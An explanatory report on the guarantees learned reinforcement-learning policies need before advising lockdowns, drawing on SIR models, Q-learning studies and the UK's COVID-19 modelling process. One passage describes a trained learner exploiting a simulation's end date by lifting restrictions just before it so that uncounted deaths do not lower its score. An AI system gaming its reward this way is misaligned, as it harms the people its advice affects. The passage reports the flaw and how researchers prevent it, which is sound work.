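# What guarantees should be required before learned policies advise epidemic interventions

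## From an epidemic model to a recommended action

An epidemic model is a set of rules for calculating how an infection spreads through a population. Modellers feed in a measure, such as closing schools for two months, and get back a projection of infections, hospital admissions and deaths. Report 9, the Imperial College London projections of March 2020, was advice of this kind. Colas, Rouillon and colleagues (2020) explain in *EpidemiOptim* that researchers usually think up a few fairly coarse strategies, run each through a model fitted to data, and compare the results. People therefore choose both the strategies to test and the outcome they prefer.

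A learned policy is a rule, found by computer search or training, that takes the latest information about the epidemic and returns an action, such as locking down, reopening or vaccinating a particular group next. Nobody has to think of the strategy beforehand, which Colas and colleagues see as the attraction, since there are far too many possible strategies to go through by hand. The epidemic model becomes the simulator in which a computer tries out actions and keeps the ones that score well. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 papers on such systems and describes training in a simulated epidemic as typical. The well-known exception is the system that chose which travellers to test at the Greek border in 2020. Any guarantee about a learned policy therefore depends first on the assumptions in its simulator.

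### The equations underneath

The simplest simulators are compartmental models, which count people in groups and move them between the groups at set rates. The SIR model has three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infectious people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who can do neither. Write S for the susceptible fraction of the population and I for the infectious fraction. (The recovered are whoever is left over, and the letter R has another job below.) Then

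dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

The term βSI is the daily flow of new infections. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible, and the recovery rate γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. The examples from here on use β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, an infectious person infects 0.3 others a day for an average of 1/γ = 10 days, or 3 in total. This total is the reproduction number, R = βS/γ, which falls as fewer people remain susceptible.

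At the start, the infectious fraction grows at a rate of β − γ = 0.2 per day, so it doubles every three and a half days. Growth stops when R falls to 1. With γ fixed and nearly everyone still susceptible, that requires β to drop from 0.3 to 0.1, so contacts must fall by two thirds (assuming that transmission falls in proportion to contacts). Without intervention, the epidemic peaks once two thirds of the population have caught the disease, when about 30% of people are infectious. The 30% comes from a formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, which *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) traces to the original 1927 work on the SIR model.

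The SEIR model adds a group of exposed people, E, who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. They become infectious at a rate σ:

dS/dt = −βSI

dE/dt = βSI − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

Suppose people spend five days in this group on average, so σ = 0.2. R is still 3 and contacts must still fall by two thirds, but the early growth rate halves to 0.1 per day and the doubling time rises to seven days. In practice, a government sees the early growth and has to infer R from it. If cases double every three and a half days, both models can match that growth equally well, but the SIR model implies an R of 3 and a cut in contacts of two thirds, while the SEIR model with a five-day delay implies an R of 6 and a cut of five sixths.

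The size of the cut also depends on the goal of the measures. *A simple criterion to design optimal non-pharmaceutical interventions for mitigating epidemic outbreaks* (Angulo, Castaños and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the infectious fraction never exceed a ceiling, not that the epidemic stop growing. With R at 3 and a ceiling of 10% of the population, a cut of 43% is enough in the SIR model, provided it begins in time and lasts until a rebound can no longer exceed the ceiling. Stopping growth at the same R takes a cut of two thirds. A computer searching for a policy will optimize for whichever goal its designers specify.

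### Writing the question down

Researchers describe the step from an epidemic model to a recommended action in terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to choose actions that raise a total score over time. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly complete example based on intensive-care data from England.

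The state is everything about the epidemic at one moment that bears on its future. In the SIR model the state is S and I, and in the simulator of Iannucci and colleagues it is 14 counts covering vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Governments never see the state and have to rely on an observation, which in this case is the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Two thousand occupied beds require different measures depending on whether the number is rising or falling, but a policy whose only input is the number of beds has to recommend the same thing both times. A policy can use a longer history instead, but the exact best policy for a partly hidden state is "wildly intractable" to compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field.

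Reporting delays and missed infections also distort case counts. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) tests control strategies under reporting delays that average a week and, separately, under a system that detects 30% of infections. If both apply in the running SIR example, where infections grow at 0.2 per day, today's reported cases are about 7% of today's true infections.

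A policy chooses each action from a set list. Iannucci and colleagues allow four levels, from no intervention to full lockdown, with a new choice every ten days. Beregi and Parag allow three: do nothing, halve R, or cut it by 80% (lockdown). If R starts at 3, these actions leave it at 3, 1.5 and 0.6, so only lockdown stops early growth, and holding infections level requires switching between lockdown and a looser option. What people do may also differ from the chosen action. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats both the action and the infection count as uncertain, because people cannot follow a lockdown date exactly and officials cannot count infections exactly.

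The reward is the score for each step. In the English example it is a negative number that combines a penalty for every occupied intensive-care bed with a penalty for measures, which rises with their strictness and with how long they have lasted. The learner tries to maximize the total reward over a horizon, the period that counts. Beregi and Parag look 12 to 14 days ahead, while Iannucci and colleagues look 100 days ahead. Most systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Iannucci and colleagues compare two ways of finding a policy and use a factor of 0.95 for both, but they apply it per day in one and per ten-day block in the other. A full intensive-care ward 100 days from now therefore counts for about 0.6% of its weight in the first method and 60% in the second, so the two methods are solving slightly different problems.

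Colas and colleagues point out another problem with horizons. Unlike a real epidemic, a simulated one must end on some date. A learner that can tell the end is near can improve its score by lifting all restrictions just before it, because the deaths that follow are not counted. They address this by hiding the date, and the fact that the run is ending, from the learner.

A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It can be a table, three thresholds or a neural network with millions of parameters.

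### Finding the policy

Value-based learning works out how good each action is and reads the policy off from that. Iannucci and colleagues use Q-learning, the classic method of this type. They sort intensive-care occupancy into 200 bins and keep a table with one entry, Q, for each pair of bin and action, 800 in all. Each entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that bin and choosing well afterwards. After every simulated ten-day block the computer corrects one entry:

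new Q = old Q + α × (reward + d × best Q in the next bin − old Q)

Here α is a small step size and d is the discount factor. Once the entries settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry in the current bin.

For each decision, training takes 80,000 simulated episodes of 100 days for each of 25 plausible sets of transmission rates. Iannucci and colleagues also tried learning during the epidemic, correcting the table once every ten days, which allowed 30 corrections over 300 days for 800 entries. The resulting policy reacted late and did worse than the measures England took. Alamo, Reina and Milla Gata (2020), in *Data-Driven Methods to Monitor, Model, Forecast and Control Covid-19 Pandemic*, had already listed among the limits of reinforcement learning that nobody can train a policy by trial and error on a live epidemic, so the method depends on a realistic simulator.

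Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy directly, without using the table. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers that gives each action a probability. The computer runs many simulated epidemics, then changes the numbers slightly so that actions followed by better-than-expected totals become more likely. Liu and colleagues describe one such system that divides a daily supply of vaccine between regions, a problem with too many possible actions to list in a table.

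Plain search is cruder but much easier to explain to a minister. Iannucci and colleagues also consider rules with three occupancy thresholds, each triggering a stricter level of measures. The computer tries combinations of thresholds from a grid, simulates 100 days under each with the same 25 sets of transmission rates, and keeps the combination with the best average score. The result is still a learned policy, even without a neural network, and it depends just as heavily on the simulator.

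In classical optimal control, which is older than all of these methods, the mathematician takes the equations as given and derives the best intervention from them instead of sampling simulated epidemics. *Optimal control for a SIR epidemic model with limited quarantine* proves, for example, that when the social cost is linear in the strictness of quarantine, the best plan switches between mild and strict quarantine at most twice. The answer is often a schedule for a given starting point, with one action on day 20 and another on day 50, for instance. Such a schedule contains no instruction for an epidemic that departs from the predicted path. *Disease-dependent interaction policies to support health and economic outcomes* reports that a government following an optimal schedule 30 days late relaxes the lockdown when the true optimum would keep it, and that deaths are then far higher if isolating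 infected people works only moderately well. Angulo and colleagues instead derive their solution as a rule on S and I, which makes it a policy in the sense used here, but few models are simple enough to allow that.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A guarantee here means a statement about how a system behaves, together with its assumptions and the strength of its support. There are four kinds of support.

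A tested guarantee is a statement that the policy did well in particular trials. Iannucci and colleagues simulated 300 days of England's epidemic from August 2020, ten times with different random draws. At the lowest of three settings for the cost of restrictions, both of their policies kept intensive care less full than the historical measures did and earned a better total reward. These results are real evidence, but the same model, fitted to the full English record, generated both the training and the trial epidemics. The guarantee therefore covers only ten runs under that model's assumptions.

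A statistical guarantee bounds how often the policy fails, at a stated confidence. If a policy keeps intensive care within capacity in all of 1,000 independent simulated epidemics, one can state with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of such epidemics. With ten successful runs, the bound would be 26%. Extra runs take little compute, and Beregi and Parag already use 1,000 per setting to compare strategies. But the bound applies only to epidemics drawn from the same distribution as the test runs, and more runs would not bring that distribution closer to the real one. For instance, Beregi and Parag assume in most of their runs that the effect of each measure on R is known exactly, which was never the case in 2020.

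A proved guarantee is derived mathematically from stated dynamics. Angulo and colleagues prove that the SIR model has a safe zone, a set of states from which a government can lift every restriction without the infectious fraction ever exceeding the ceiling. In the running example, where R is 3 and the ceiling is 10%, lifting restrictions when 60% of people remain susceptible is safe as long as no more than 2.9% are infectious. This result has no margin of error or confidence level, but it depends on the value of R. If R is actually 4, because of a new variant or a poor early estimate, the same decision leads to a rebound that peaks at 16%. The model itself can also be wrong. When Angulo and colleagues tested their SIR-based rule on a simulated SEIR epidemic with a seven-day incubation period, it kept infections within the ceiling if R was below 2.5 and the estimate of R was less than 30%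 off. At higher values of R, including the running example's 3, infections could exceed the ceiling.

The most extreme example comes from Morris and colleagues, who prove which 28-day intervention lowers the SIR peak the most. For COVID-like values, it cuts the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%, but starting it one week late leaves the peak barely lower than with no intervention. The theorem still holds, because it assumes the intervention starts on the right day. Learned policies seldom have even a proof of this kind. Standard proofs that Q-learning converges to the best policy require an input that captures the whole state, and Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that bed occupancy does not. They show that their Q-table stabilizes in experiments, so their claim of convergence is tested rather than proved.

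A procedural guarantee concerns what people do around the system. For example, it might require a named chief epidemiologist to approve any recommendation to lift a lockdown before it goes out. The European Commission's 2020 criteria for lifting restrictions, which Alamo and colleagues reproduce, are a sustained fall in the spread of the disease, enough hospital capacity, and enough testing to detect a resurgence. These would become a procedural guarantee if a specific person had to confirm all three before anything reopened. This kind of guarantee does not depend on an accurate simulator, but approval does not make a recommendation correct. The guarantee also assumes that the official has the time and information to spot a bad recommendation and the authority to refuse it.

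## How epidemiological models advised governments during COVID-19

In the UK, university teams ran epidemic models, and a committee called SPI-M-O compared their results. A second committee, SAGE, combined those results with other scientific evidence, and two senior advisers briefed the ministers, who made the decisions. This process was a procedural guarantee, and a trained system that recommends measures directly would replace most of it. It therefore matters which errors the process caught in 2020 and which it missed.

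### From the modelling team to the minister

The teams worked at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), Warwick, Exeter and other universities. Each built its own simulator and chose most of its own assumptions. Officials supplied some of the others, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout, according to *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of the government's technical report on the pandemic. Some assumptions were guesses at first, such as how well the vaccines would work, because nobody yet had real-world data on them.

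SPI-M-O was the operational arm of the government's standing group on pandemic modelling. Its members challenged each other's results, and from about May 2020 they also combined their estimates of R statistically, using at least three models and often more than ten. A coding error in one model is unlikely to appear in the others, and when models disagree, their builders have a reason to find out why. The members also combined projections for the next few weeks and simple scenarios in which R takes an assumed value from a given date. They did not combine the longer, more detailed scenarios, in which a team assumes particular measures and works out their effects over months. The most formal check therefore covered the state of the epidemic and its course under a given R. Members still relied on discussion to judge whether a particular measure would produce that R, and a learned policy has to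 get that judgement right.

In March 2020 the committee had few models to discuss. *Chapter 5* gives three models as the ideal minimum, but Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, recalls that early on only Imperial, where he led the modelling, and LSHTM had well-developed models of what measures would do. Smaller teams could not move their staff onto the pandemic as quickly. Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller on SPI-M-O, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the dominance of these two institutions made the advice less robust. Ferguson replies that no other country involved as many teams and that Imperial was never SAGE's only source. Both can be right, since the committee had only two models that could address a lockdown when the government was deciding on the first one, but had plenty of models by the end of 2020.

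It is also unclear how independent the teams were. *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* (McCabe and Donnelly, 2021) reports a survey of people who had sat on SAGE, SPI-M-O and similar bodies, in which 79% of respondents thought the models generally rested on similar assumptions. Agreement between such models is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose each of three models has an independent 10% chance of containing a serious coding error, and all three use the same parameter, which has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. The chance that all three contain coding errors is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that the parameter misleads all three is 1 in 10, and the models may well agree with each other when that happens.

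SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, considered the modelling alongside evidence from virologists, clinicians and behavioural scientists. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Its official output, the minutes, gave a single consensus view. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), found that these minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued to the Inquiry that a single view leaves ministers with too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, thought that presenting several opinions would be worse, because a prime minister would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. The Inquiry mostly agreed with Van-Tam, but it wants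 future minutes to state confidence, explain the sources of uncertainty and set out a range of options.

Reaching consensus also takes time. Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's co-chair, put the delay at two days at most, which the Inquiry considered worthwhile. Ferguson later estimated that infections were doubling about every four days in mid-March 2020, a rate at which they would grow by roughly 40% in two days. He also describes a much longer delay. Imperial published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, on 11 February, but SPI-M-O wanted comparable figures from other teams and did not report an estimate in its consensus statement until March.

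The last step, from advisers to ministers, had the weakest checks. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Matthew Keeling, a Warwick modeller, told the Inquiry that politicians often asked questions far beyond the scope of any model. Ministers also confused scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, with forecasts of what will happen. In autumn 2020 the modellers drafted worst-case scenarios for the winter, and the government used them in public to justify a second lockdown. When the epidemic took a different course, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers as if the scenarios had been forecasts that turned out wrong.

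No group gave ministers economic advice equivalent to SAGE's scientific advice. The Treasury had no estimate of how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. Its officials thought that no reliable model of these losses was possible. Ministers therefore had numerical estimates for the epidemic but mostly general warnings about the economy.

### Report 9

Imperial College London published Report 9 on 16 March 2020. Report 9 examined which measures could keep deaths and hospital demand down in Britain and the United States during the long wait for a vaccine. It used an agent-based model, which simulates individual people and their contacts, adapted from earlier work on pandemic influenza. It tested combinations of five measures: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, distancing for the over-70s, distancing for everybody, and closing schools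 and universities.

The team compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic and protects the people most at risk without necessarily stopping growth, while suppression brings R below 1 and keeps it there. With no measures at all, the model projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain. The best mitigation strategy roughly halved deaths, but intensive-care demand still peaked at about eight times hospitals' expanded capacity. Only suppression kept demand within capacity, and the team expected infections to rebound whenever suppression stopped.

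Three days before Report 9 was published, SAGE had recorded its unanimous view that complete suppression would lead to a second peak. Much of Report 9 deals with this problem. In its suppression runs, distancing and school closures began when weekly intensive-care cases rose above one threshold and stopped when they fell below a lower one. In the run used as an illustration, measures began at 100 cases a week and ended at 50. Report 9 estimated that distancing would have to be in force at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

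The best-known piece of modelling from the pandemic already contained a threshold rule. In reinforcement-learning terms, this rule is a policy with intensive-care cases as its main observation and two actions. Because its two thresholds differ, the rule also has a little memory. At 75 cases a week, which is between the thresholds, it keeps measures on if they are already on and off if they are already off. This partly makes up for not observing whether cases are rising or falling.

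People chose the thresholds. The team simulated several settings and tabulated the deaths, peak demand for beds and share of time under restrictions for each, so readers could weigh these outcomes themselves. Iannucci and colleagues' threshold search instead has the computer choose the setting by a single score.

A rule like this reacts to the epidemic, but its safety margin still depends on the simulator. Intensive-care cases trail infections. With a two-week lag, if infections double every five days until measures begin, weekly intensive-care cases will rise to about seven times the threshold even if the measures stop growth in infections at once. If infections double every four days, weekly cases will rise to about eleven times the threshold. Some SPI-M-O members thought the advisers had misjudged the doubling time before mid-March. Ferguson now puts it at 3.7 to 4.2 days, which he says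 was within the range that Report 9 explored.

Instead of adopting the switching rule, ministers set up their own schemes, including a national alert system in May 2020 and local tiers of restrictions in October. Ferguson considers the failure to consult SAGE properly on these two schemes one of the year's more serious lapses. By September, he writes, the government seemed to have forgotten that infections rebound when suppression ends.

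Feedback worked much better in spring 2021, when England lifted its restrictions in steps. The modellers found that the outcome depended mainly on how well vaccines worked and how people behaved, which no one could know beforehand, so they recommended timing the steps by the data rather than by fixed dates. After each step, officials could see which projected path the epidemic was following before they took the next. *Chapter 5* treats this as an excellent example of modelling fitted to the decision.

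Report 9 became famous for concluding that suppression was the only viable strategy. Ferguson explains that his team used "viable" to mean that a strategy met the government's goal of not overwhelming the health service, which ministers had only recently spelled out. The team called suppression the least bad option and did not weigh its economic costs. It also did not present its two-year model runs as forecasts. Woolhouse objected that nobody could predict an epidemic that far ahead. Ferguson agrees, but compares the runs to climate projections, which are useful even though they don't forecast the weather on a given day.

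The results were stated more precisely than the assumptions about each measure's effect justified. For example, the team assumed that distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. Ferguson says that these reductions were illustrative, because no data existed on untried measures, and that they matched earlier modelling for SAGE. He stands by most of the assumptions, but not those about transmission among young children and how well older people could shield themselves. Using the same figures as the earlier SAGE work made the results easier to compare, but it also meant that the comparison could not expose a mistake in those figures.

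Before the first lockdown, SAGE had seen Imperial's results alongside similar ones from LSHTM, which used a different model and also found that intensive care would be overwhelmed. Revised estimates of the doubling time also reached SAGE in March, and modellers interviewed for a BBC documentary credit those with setting off the lockdown. Imperial's Report 9 nevertheless has a reputation as the document that caused it. The government announced voluntary measures on the day the report came out and a mandatory lockdown a week later. McCabe and Donnelly, who compared the Imperial and LSHTM studies, accept that a model's influence on a decision is difficult to measure.

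The Imperial team released its code about a month after the report. Ferguson attributes the delay to 18-hour days and the time it took to tidy the program up with engineers from GitHub. Outsiders therefore could not check the code before the lockdown, and the version they eventually received had been reworked. They could still use it to test how strongly the results depended on the inputs. Ferguson argues that the main conclusions never depended on this code, since LSHTM and Imperial's own later Report 12 reached similar ones with different models. That agreement is good evidence against programming errors as the source of the conclusions, but it does not rule out a wrong assumption shared by the models.

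### The argument over the modellers

Critics called the modellers relentless pessimists. Ferguson replies that Report 12 projected 20 million deaths worldwide under mitigation, close to the estimated 15 to 20 million excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. This match supports his reply less than it seems to, because the scenario left out vaccines and more dangerous variants, and many countries went well beyond mitigation. Errors in opposite directions could easily have produced the same total.

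A more serious dispute concerns how much the measures achieved. In June 2020 the Imperial team estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries. The team did not estimate the effect of people voluntarily becoming more careful, because there was little data on it. Ferguson himself notes that Sweden brought R below 1 while relying largely on voluntary distancing. If a simulator attributes the whole fall in infections to government orders, a policy trained in it will overestimate their effect. It may recommend a lockdown that adds little to what people are already doing, or lift one too readily on the assumption that the next will work just as well.

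The Inquiry faced the same difficulty. Its 2025 report summary stated that modelling had "established" that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) called this "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by about 3% on average. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculation as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

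A cut of nearly half is conceivable. When infections double every four days, they more than triple in a week, so acting a week earlier could matter a great deal if the measures are what stopped the growth. The average effect of many lockdowns, imposed at all stages of an epidemic, is weak evidence about the effect of imposing one lockdown earlier, during the fastest phase. But the argument depends mostly on the measures having stopped the growth, which one model cannot establish.

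The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), took no side on lockdowns but found that the report's summary overstated the certainty of the modelling result and misdescribed the scenario. Ferguson confirmed that the modelled scenario brought forward both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March, not the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* (2026), Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on summaries. He defended the overall finding, which he said rests on all the evidence rather than one model. The error is somewhat concerning because the Inquiry's own report criticises ministers for misreading scenarios. The main text was properly cautious ("estimated", "could have"), but the summary of its 800 pages dropped that caution. A learned policy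 omits even more, because it outputs only the name of an action.

The modellers also have defenders. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under sustained pressure and needs no fundamental change. One submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that nobody had offered a convincing alternative. In McCabe and Donnelly's survey of advisers, 82% thought the range of scenarios was at least reasonably broad, and 85% said discussions with decision-makers had at least sometimes shaped that range. However, only 46 of the 174 people invited took part, they were largely judging their own work, and Donnelly co-wrote Report 9. The survey and 11 interviews are therefore better evidence of how advisers saw the system than of how well it performed.

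The UK government may not act on several of the Inquiry's proposals on modelling. The Inquiry's chapter on scientific advice makes four formal recommendations, including a register of experts and prompt publication of technical advice. Its proposals to record confidence levels in minutes, train ministers in what models can do, and give scientists feedback on how their advice was used appear only in the surrounding text. In its 2026 response, the government concentrates on the report's 19 formal recommendations and says it has passed the other findings to officials "for consideration".

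### What one trained system would lose

Comparison between teams would be the first safeguard lost. If a single system recommends a full lockdown, there is no second result to compare with it, and a coding error in its simulator can pass straight into the advice. Training five copies from different random starting points would not help much, because all five would learn in the same simulator. A better substitute is to have other teams run the recommended action and its main alternatives through simulators they built, with parameters they chose. The US Scenario Modeling Hub did something similar by giving several teams the same scenarios to project. Medley's two days would fit the schedule of a system like that of Iannucci and colleagues, which makes a new choice only every ten days. This check should be mandatory for any recommendation to impose or lift a lockdown, and the teams should list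 the assumptions they share, because agreement between their results does not test those assumptions.

Learned policies would also make disagreement between models harder to see. In late March 2020, SPI-M-O's forecast of intensive-care occupancy came with six separate model outputs, so readers could see how much they differed. But if a lockdown works best in two simulators and doing nothing works best in a third, the recommended actions can't be sensibly averaged, and a majority vote would hide the dissenting result, which most needs explaining.

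Publication carries over better to learned policies, although more has to be published. *Chapter 5* credits the release of SPI-M-O's work with greatly improving the modelling. Outsiders would need more than the training code. They would also need the simulator, its fitted parameters, the reward and the finished policy, all before the advice takes effect rather than a month later, as with Report 9. Even then, if the policy were a large neural network, they could run it on as many test epidemics as they liked but could not find the reason for a lockdown by reading it.

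Human interpretation is the hardest safeguard to replace. SPI-M-O's secretariat, which had experience of both epidemiology and government, helped to shape the modellers' work and explained the results to ministers and their advisers. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and advisers regularly had to clarify or change its requests. Unless its designers add a way to abstain, a trained policy returns an action for any input in the right format, including one from an epidemic unlike anything in its training, without warning users that the question was unsuitable.

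A trained system would have improved on 2020 in one respect, because someone would have had to write down the objective. Ferguson complains that SAGE had little idea what the government was trying to achieve, and thinks it would have turned to suppression somewhat sooner had someone declared hospital capacity a red line. John Edmunds of LSHTM told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he could not tell whether they were politically acceptable. openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’* reports Medley's testimony that the government had kept important information from the modellers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which here would have had to include a figure for the harm done by each week of restrictions. The Treasury had no such figure in 2020, and training would have run equally well with an invented one.

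## Learning when to impose and lift lockdowns

Much of the research on learned policies is about the timing of restrictions. In *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026) reviewed studies in which a trained system chooses measures such as lockdowns, distancing and school closures. They searched four databases in December 2025 and found 512 records, ten of which met their criteria, then added three more studies from reference lists. They conclude that the learned policies in all 13 studies did better than hand-made rules and the measures governments took.

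If that is right, governments have a strong reason to use these systems. But the evidence does not fully support that conclusion, mainly because many of the studies compare the learned policy with an untuned rule or with no rule at all.

### What researchers have built

Six of the 13 studies use compartmental simulators, six use agent-based ones, and one combines the two. Five learn a value for each action, as Q-learning does, four adjust the policy directly, and four do both. The policy typically picks one of three to six levels of restriction every few days. A level usually bundles several measures, so the policy can't choose them separately, for example to close bars while keeping schools open. In 11 studies, the reward weighs the harm done by the disease against the harm done by restrictions.

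The policies often receive better data than any government has. Many are given the number of people who are infectious today, which a simulator can supply exactly. Five of the systems also use recent history, which helps because infections show up in the data only after a delay. In one of these, by Ohi and colleagues, a policy with a 30-day memory did better than those with other memory lengths.

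Some reported gains are very large. Guo and colleagues simulated an outbreak in King County, Washington (population 2.2 million), with no vaccine available. Their policy ended the outbreak in 41 days with six days of lockdown, and cases peaked below 30. Under the non-adaptive alternatives, the outbreak lasted 118 to 141 days and cases peaked above 1,400. To repeat this result, a real county would have to detect the outbreak and respond while there were fewer than 30 cases.

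Other comparisons in the review cannot support its conclusion because none of them shows that a trained policy does better than what a government did. Shuvo and colleagues mainly rank learning algorithms against each other and give no figures for infections or deaths. Zong and Luo also compare their learning algorithm with two others. Samadi and colleagues' trained policy did better than an untrained one, but in their largest network the average probability of infection fell only from 0.82 to 0.78.

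Bolshov and Chumachenko acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of the studies, which range from careful statistical fitting to no fitting at all, and that their search terms favoured agent-based models. The second problem seems serious, because Liu and colleagues describe five studies that weigh limits on movement or contact against their economic cost, and only one of them is among the 13. Researchers also have little reason to publish a policy that performs worse than its baseline.

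A more recent example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted Covasim, a widely used agent-based model, to UK cases and deaths from January to May 2020. They trained policies to set the strength of lockdown, testing and contact tracing each week. In the simulator, the UK's actual measures led to 2.9 million infections, a fixed rule alternating seven days of work with seven days of lockdown led to about 1 million, and the best learned policy led to about 300,000.

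But the learned policy brought R below 1 at the end of February, a month before the real measures did, when the UK had fewer than 50 confirmed cases. If infections double every four days, they grow more than 150-fold in a month, so acting that much earlier could easily account for a tenfold difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2.9 million to the month's delay. A simple handwritten rule, "lock down in the last week of February", might have done about as well in this simulator, so the comparison gives little idea of what the training added.

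### England's epidemic, replayed

A fairer test gives a simple rule the same simulator, data and computing time as the more elaborate method. Iannucci and colleagues ran such a test for England with the three-threshold rule and the Q-learning method described earlier.

The simulator moves 68 million people between 14 groups, with the number who move each day drawn at random. Vaccinated people pass through five levels of immunity. Protection against infection starts at 50% after the first dose, rises to 80%, wanes to 60%, and jumps to 95% with the second dose. These movements follow the real daily vaccination figures. In the model, measures change only the transmission rate, which has one value for each of the four levels of intervention: none, mild closures such as the "rule of six", a semi-lockdown with people working from home, and full lockdown.

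Nobody knows these four rates in advance, so the system keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over their possible values given the data so far. It represents the posterior with 500 candidate sets of rates. Each day, it compares intensive-care occupancy with each candidate's prediction and gives more weight to the candidates that predicted well. It eventually replaces the poor ones with variations on the better ones. Daily occupancy is the only epidemic data the system needs, and Iannucci and colleagues chose it because so many countries report it.

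Their test starts in August 2020 and uses the data from March to August to compute the first posterior. They explain that starting in March, with no information about the rates, would have made the early decisions unreliable. The choice is sensible, but it leaves out the first wave, when ministers had to decide on a lockdown without having seen the effect of one in England.

Every ten days the computer draws 25 candidates from the posterior, and both methods use them to plan. The Q-learning method trains a separate table for each candidate, averages the 25 tables, and takes the action with the highest average for the current occupancy. Averaging partly accounts for uncertainty. A loose level of restriction can look best under 20 candidates and still be rejected if it overwhelms hospitals under the other five, because each day above 5,000 occupied beds carries a penalty of a million points.

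The system then receives new occupancy figures, updates the posterior and plans again, making 30 decisions in each 300-day run. Iannucci and colleagues made ten runs at each of three weights on the cost of restrictions (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). At 0.2, both methods did better than the measures actually used on bed use and reward, while choosing levels at random did badly on both. At 0.5 and 0.8, both methods tended to avoid strict measures, even when this meant higher bed use. The paper plots the totals but gives no percentage gain. Iannucci and colleagues broadly interpret the results as suggesting that England should have intervened slightly earlier and relaxed strict measures somewhat earlier.

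Q-learning and the threshold method get very similar rewards at the lowest weight. At weights of 0.5 and 0.8, Q-learning gets higher rewards, and its results vary less between the ten runs. Iannucci and colleagues attribute this advantage to Q-learning's greater flexibility and more efficient use of computing time. They also note that, to save time, the threshold method searches its whole grid only once and then tries values near its previous choice, so a poor start can affect the whole run.

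The two methods also discount the future differently, which may matter. In this simulator, patients who need intensive care enter it about 16 days after infection. A bed saved 16 days from now keeps 44% of its weight in the threshold search and 92% in Q-learning, while the restrictions that save it count in full from the first day. This puts the threshold rule at a disadvantage, probably a larger one when restrictions are expensive. With equal discounting and a full search at every decision, the threshold rule might close much of the gap with Q-learning.

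The difference matters because a minister can read three thresholds in a few seconds and argue about them, which is impossible with a table of 800 averaged values. Any system that recommends lockdowns should have to be compared with a tuned threshold rule, using the same simulator, reward and discounting. If the more complex policy does not clearly perform better, the government should use the thresholds.

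The comparison with the real measures has a bigger problem, because the replayed epidemic comes from Iannucci and colleagues' own fitted model. When a policy chooses a lockdown that England did not have, there is no record of what would have followed. The model follows the real curve closely when given the real measures, but that is only weak evidence about what other measures would have done.

Three modelling choices give reason for doubt. The model uses one transmission rate per level for the whole period, although the more transmissible Alpha variant spread through England that winter. It has no separate term for people becoming more careful on their own, so its estimates of the measures' effects include the effect of voluntary caution. Iannucci and colleagues also set the average incubation and infectious periods using occupancy data up to at least December 2020, so the policies that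 started in August benefited from information that nobody had at the time.

The published settings for severity are stranger, because they send about half of unvaccinated infectious people to intensive care. Each day, such a person has about a 9.5% chance of entering intensive care and a 9.2% chance of recovering. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer et al., 2021) cites early data from China and Italy in which 5% of people who tested positive entered intensive care. Taken at face value, the settings imply that 3,000 occupied beds go with only about 600 new infections a day, whereas England was confirming tens of thousands of cases a day in January 2021.

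The model can still match the bed counts because it needs far fewer infections to fill the beds. But then hardly anyone in the model becomes immune through infection, which affects how quickly infections rebound when a lockdown ends. Bed occupancy alone cannot expose this error, but comparing the model's infections with an independent estimate, such as one from an antibody survey, would.

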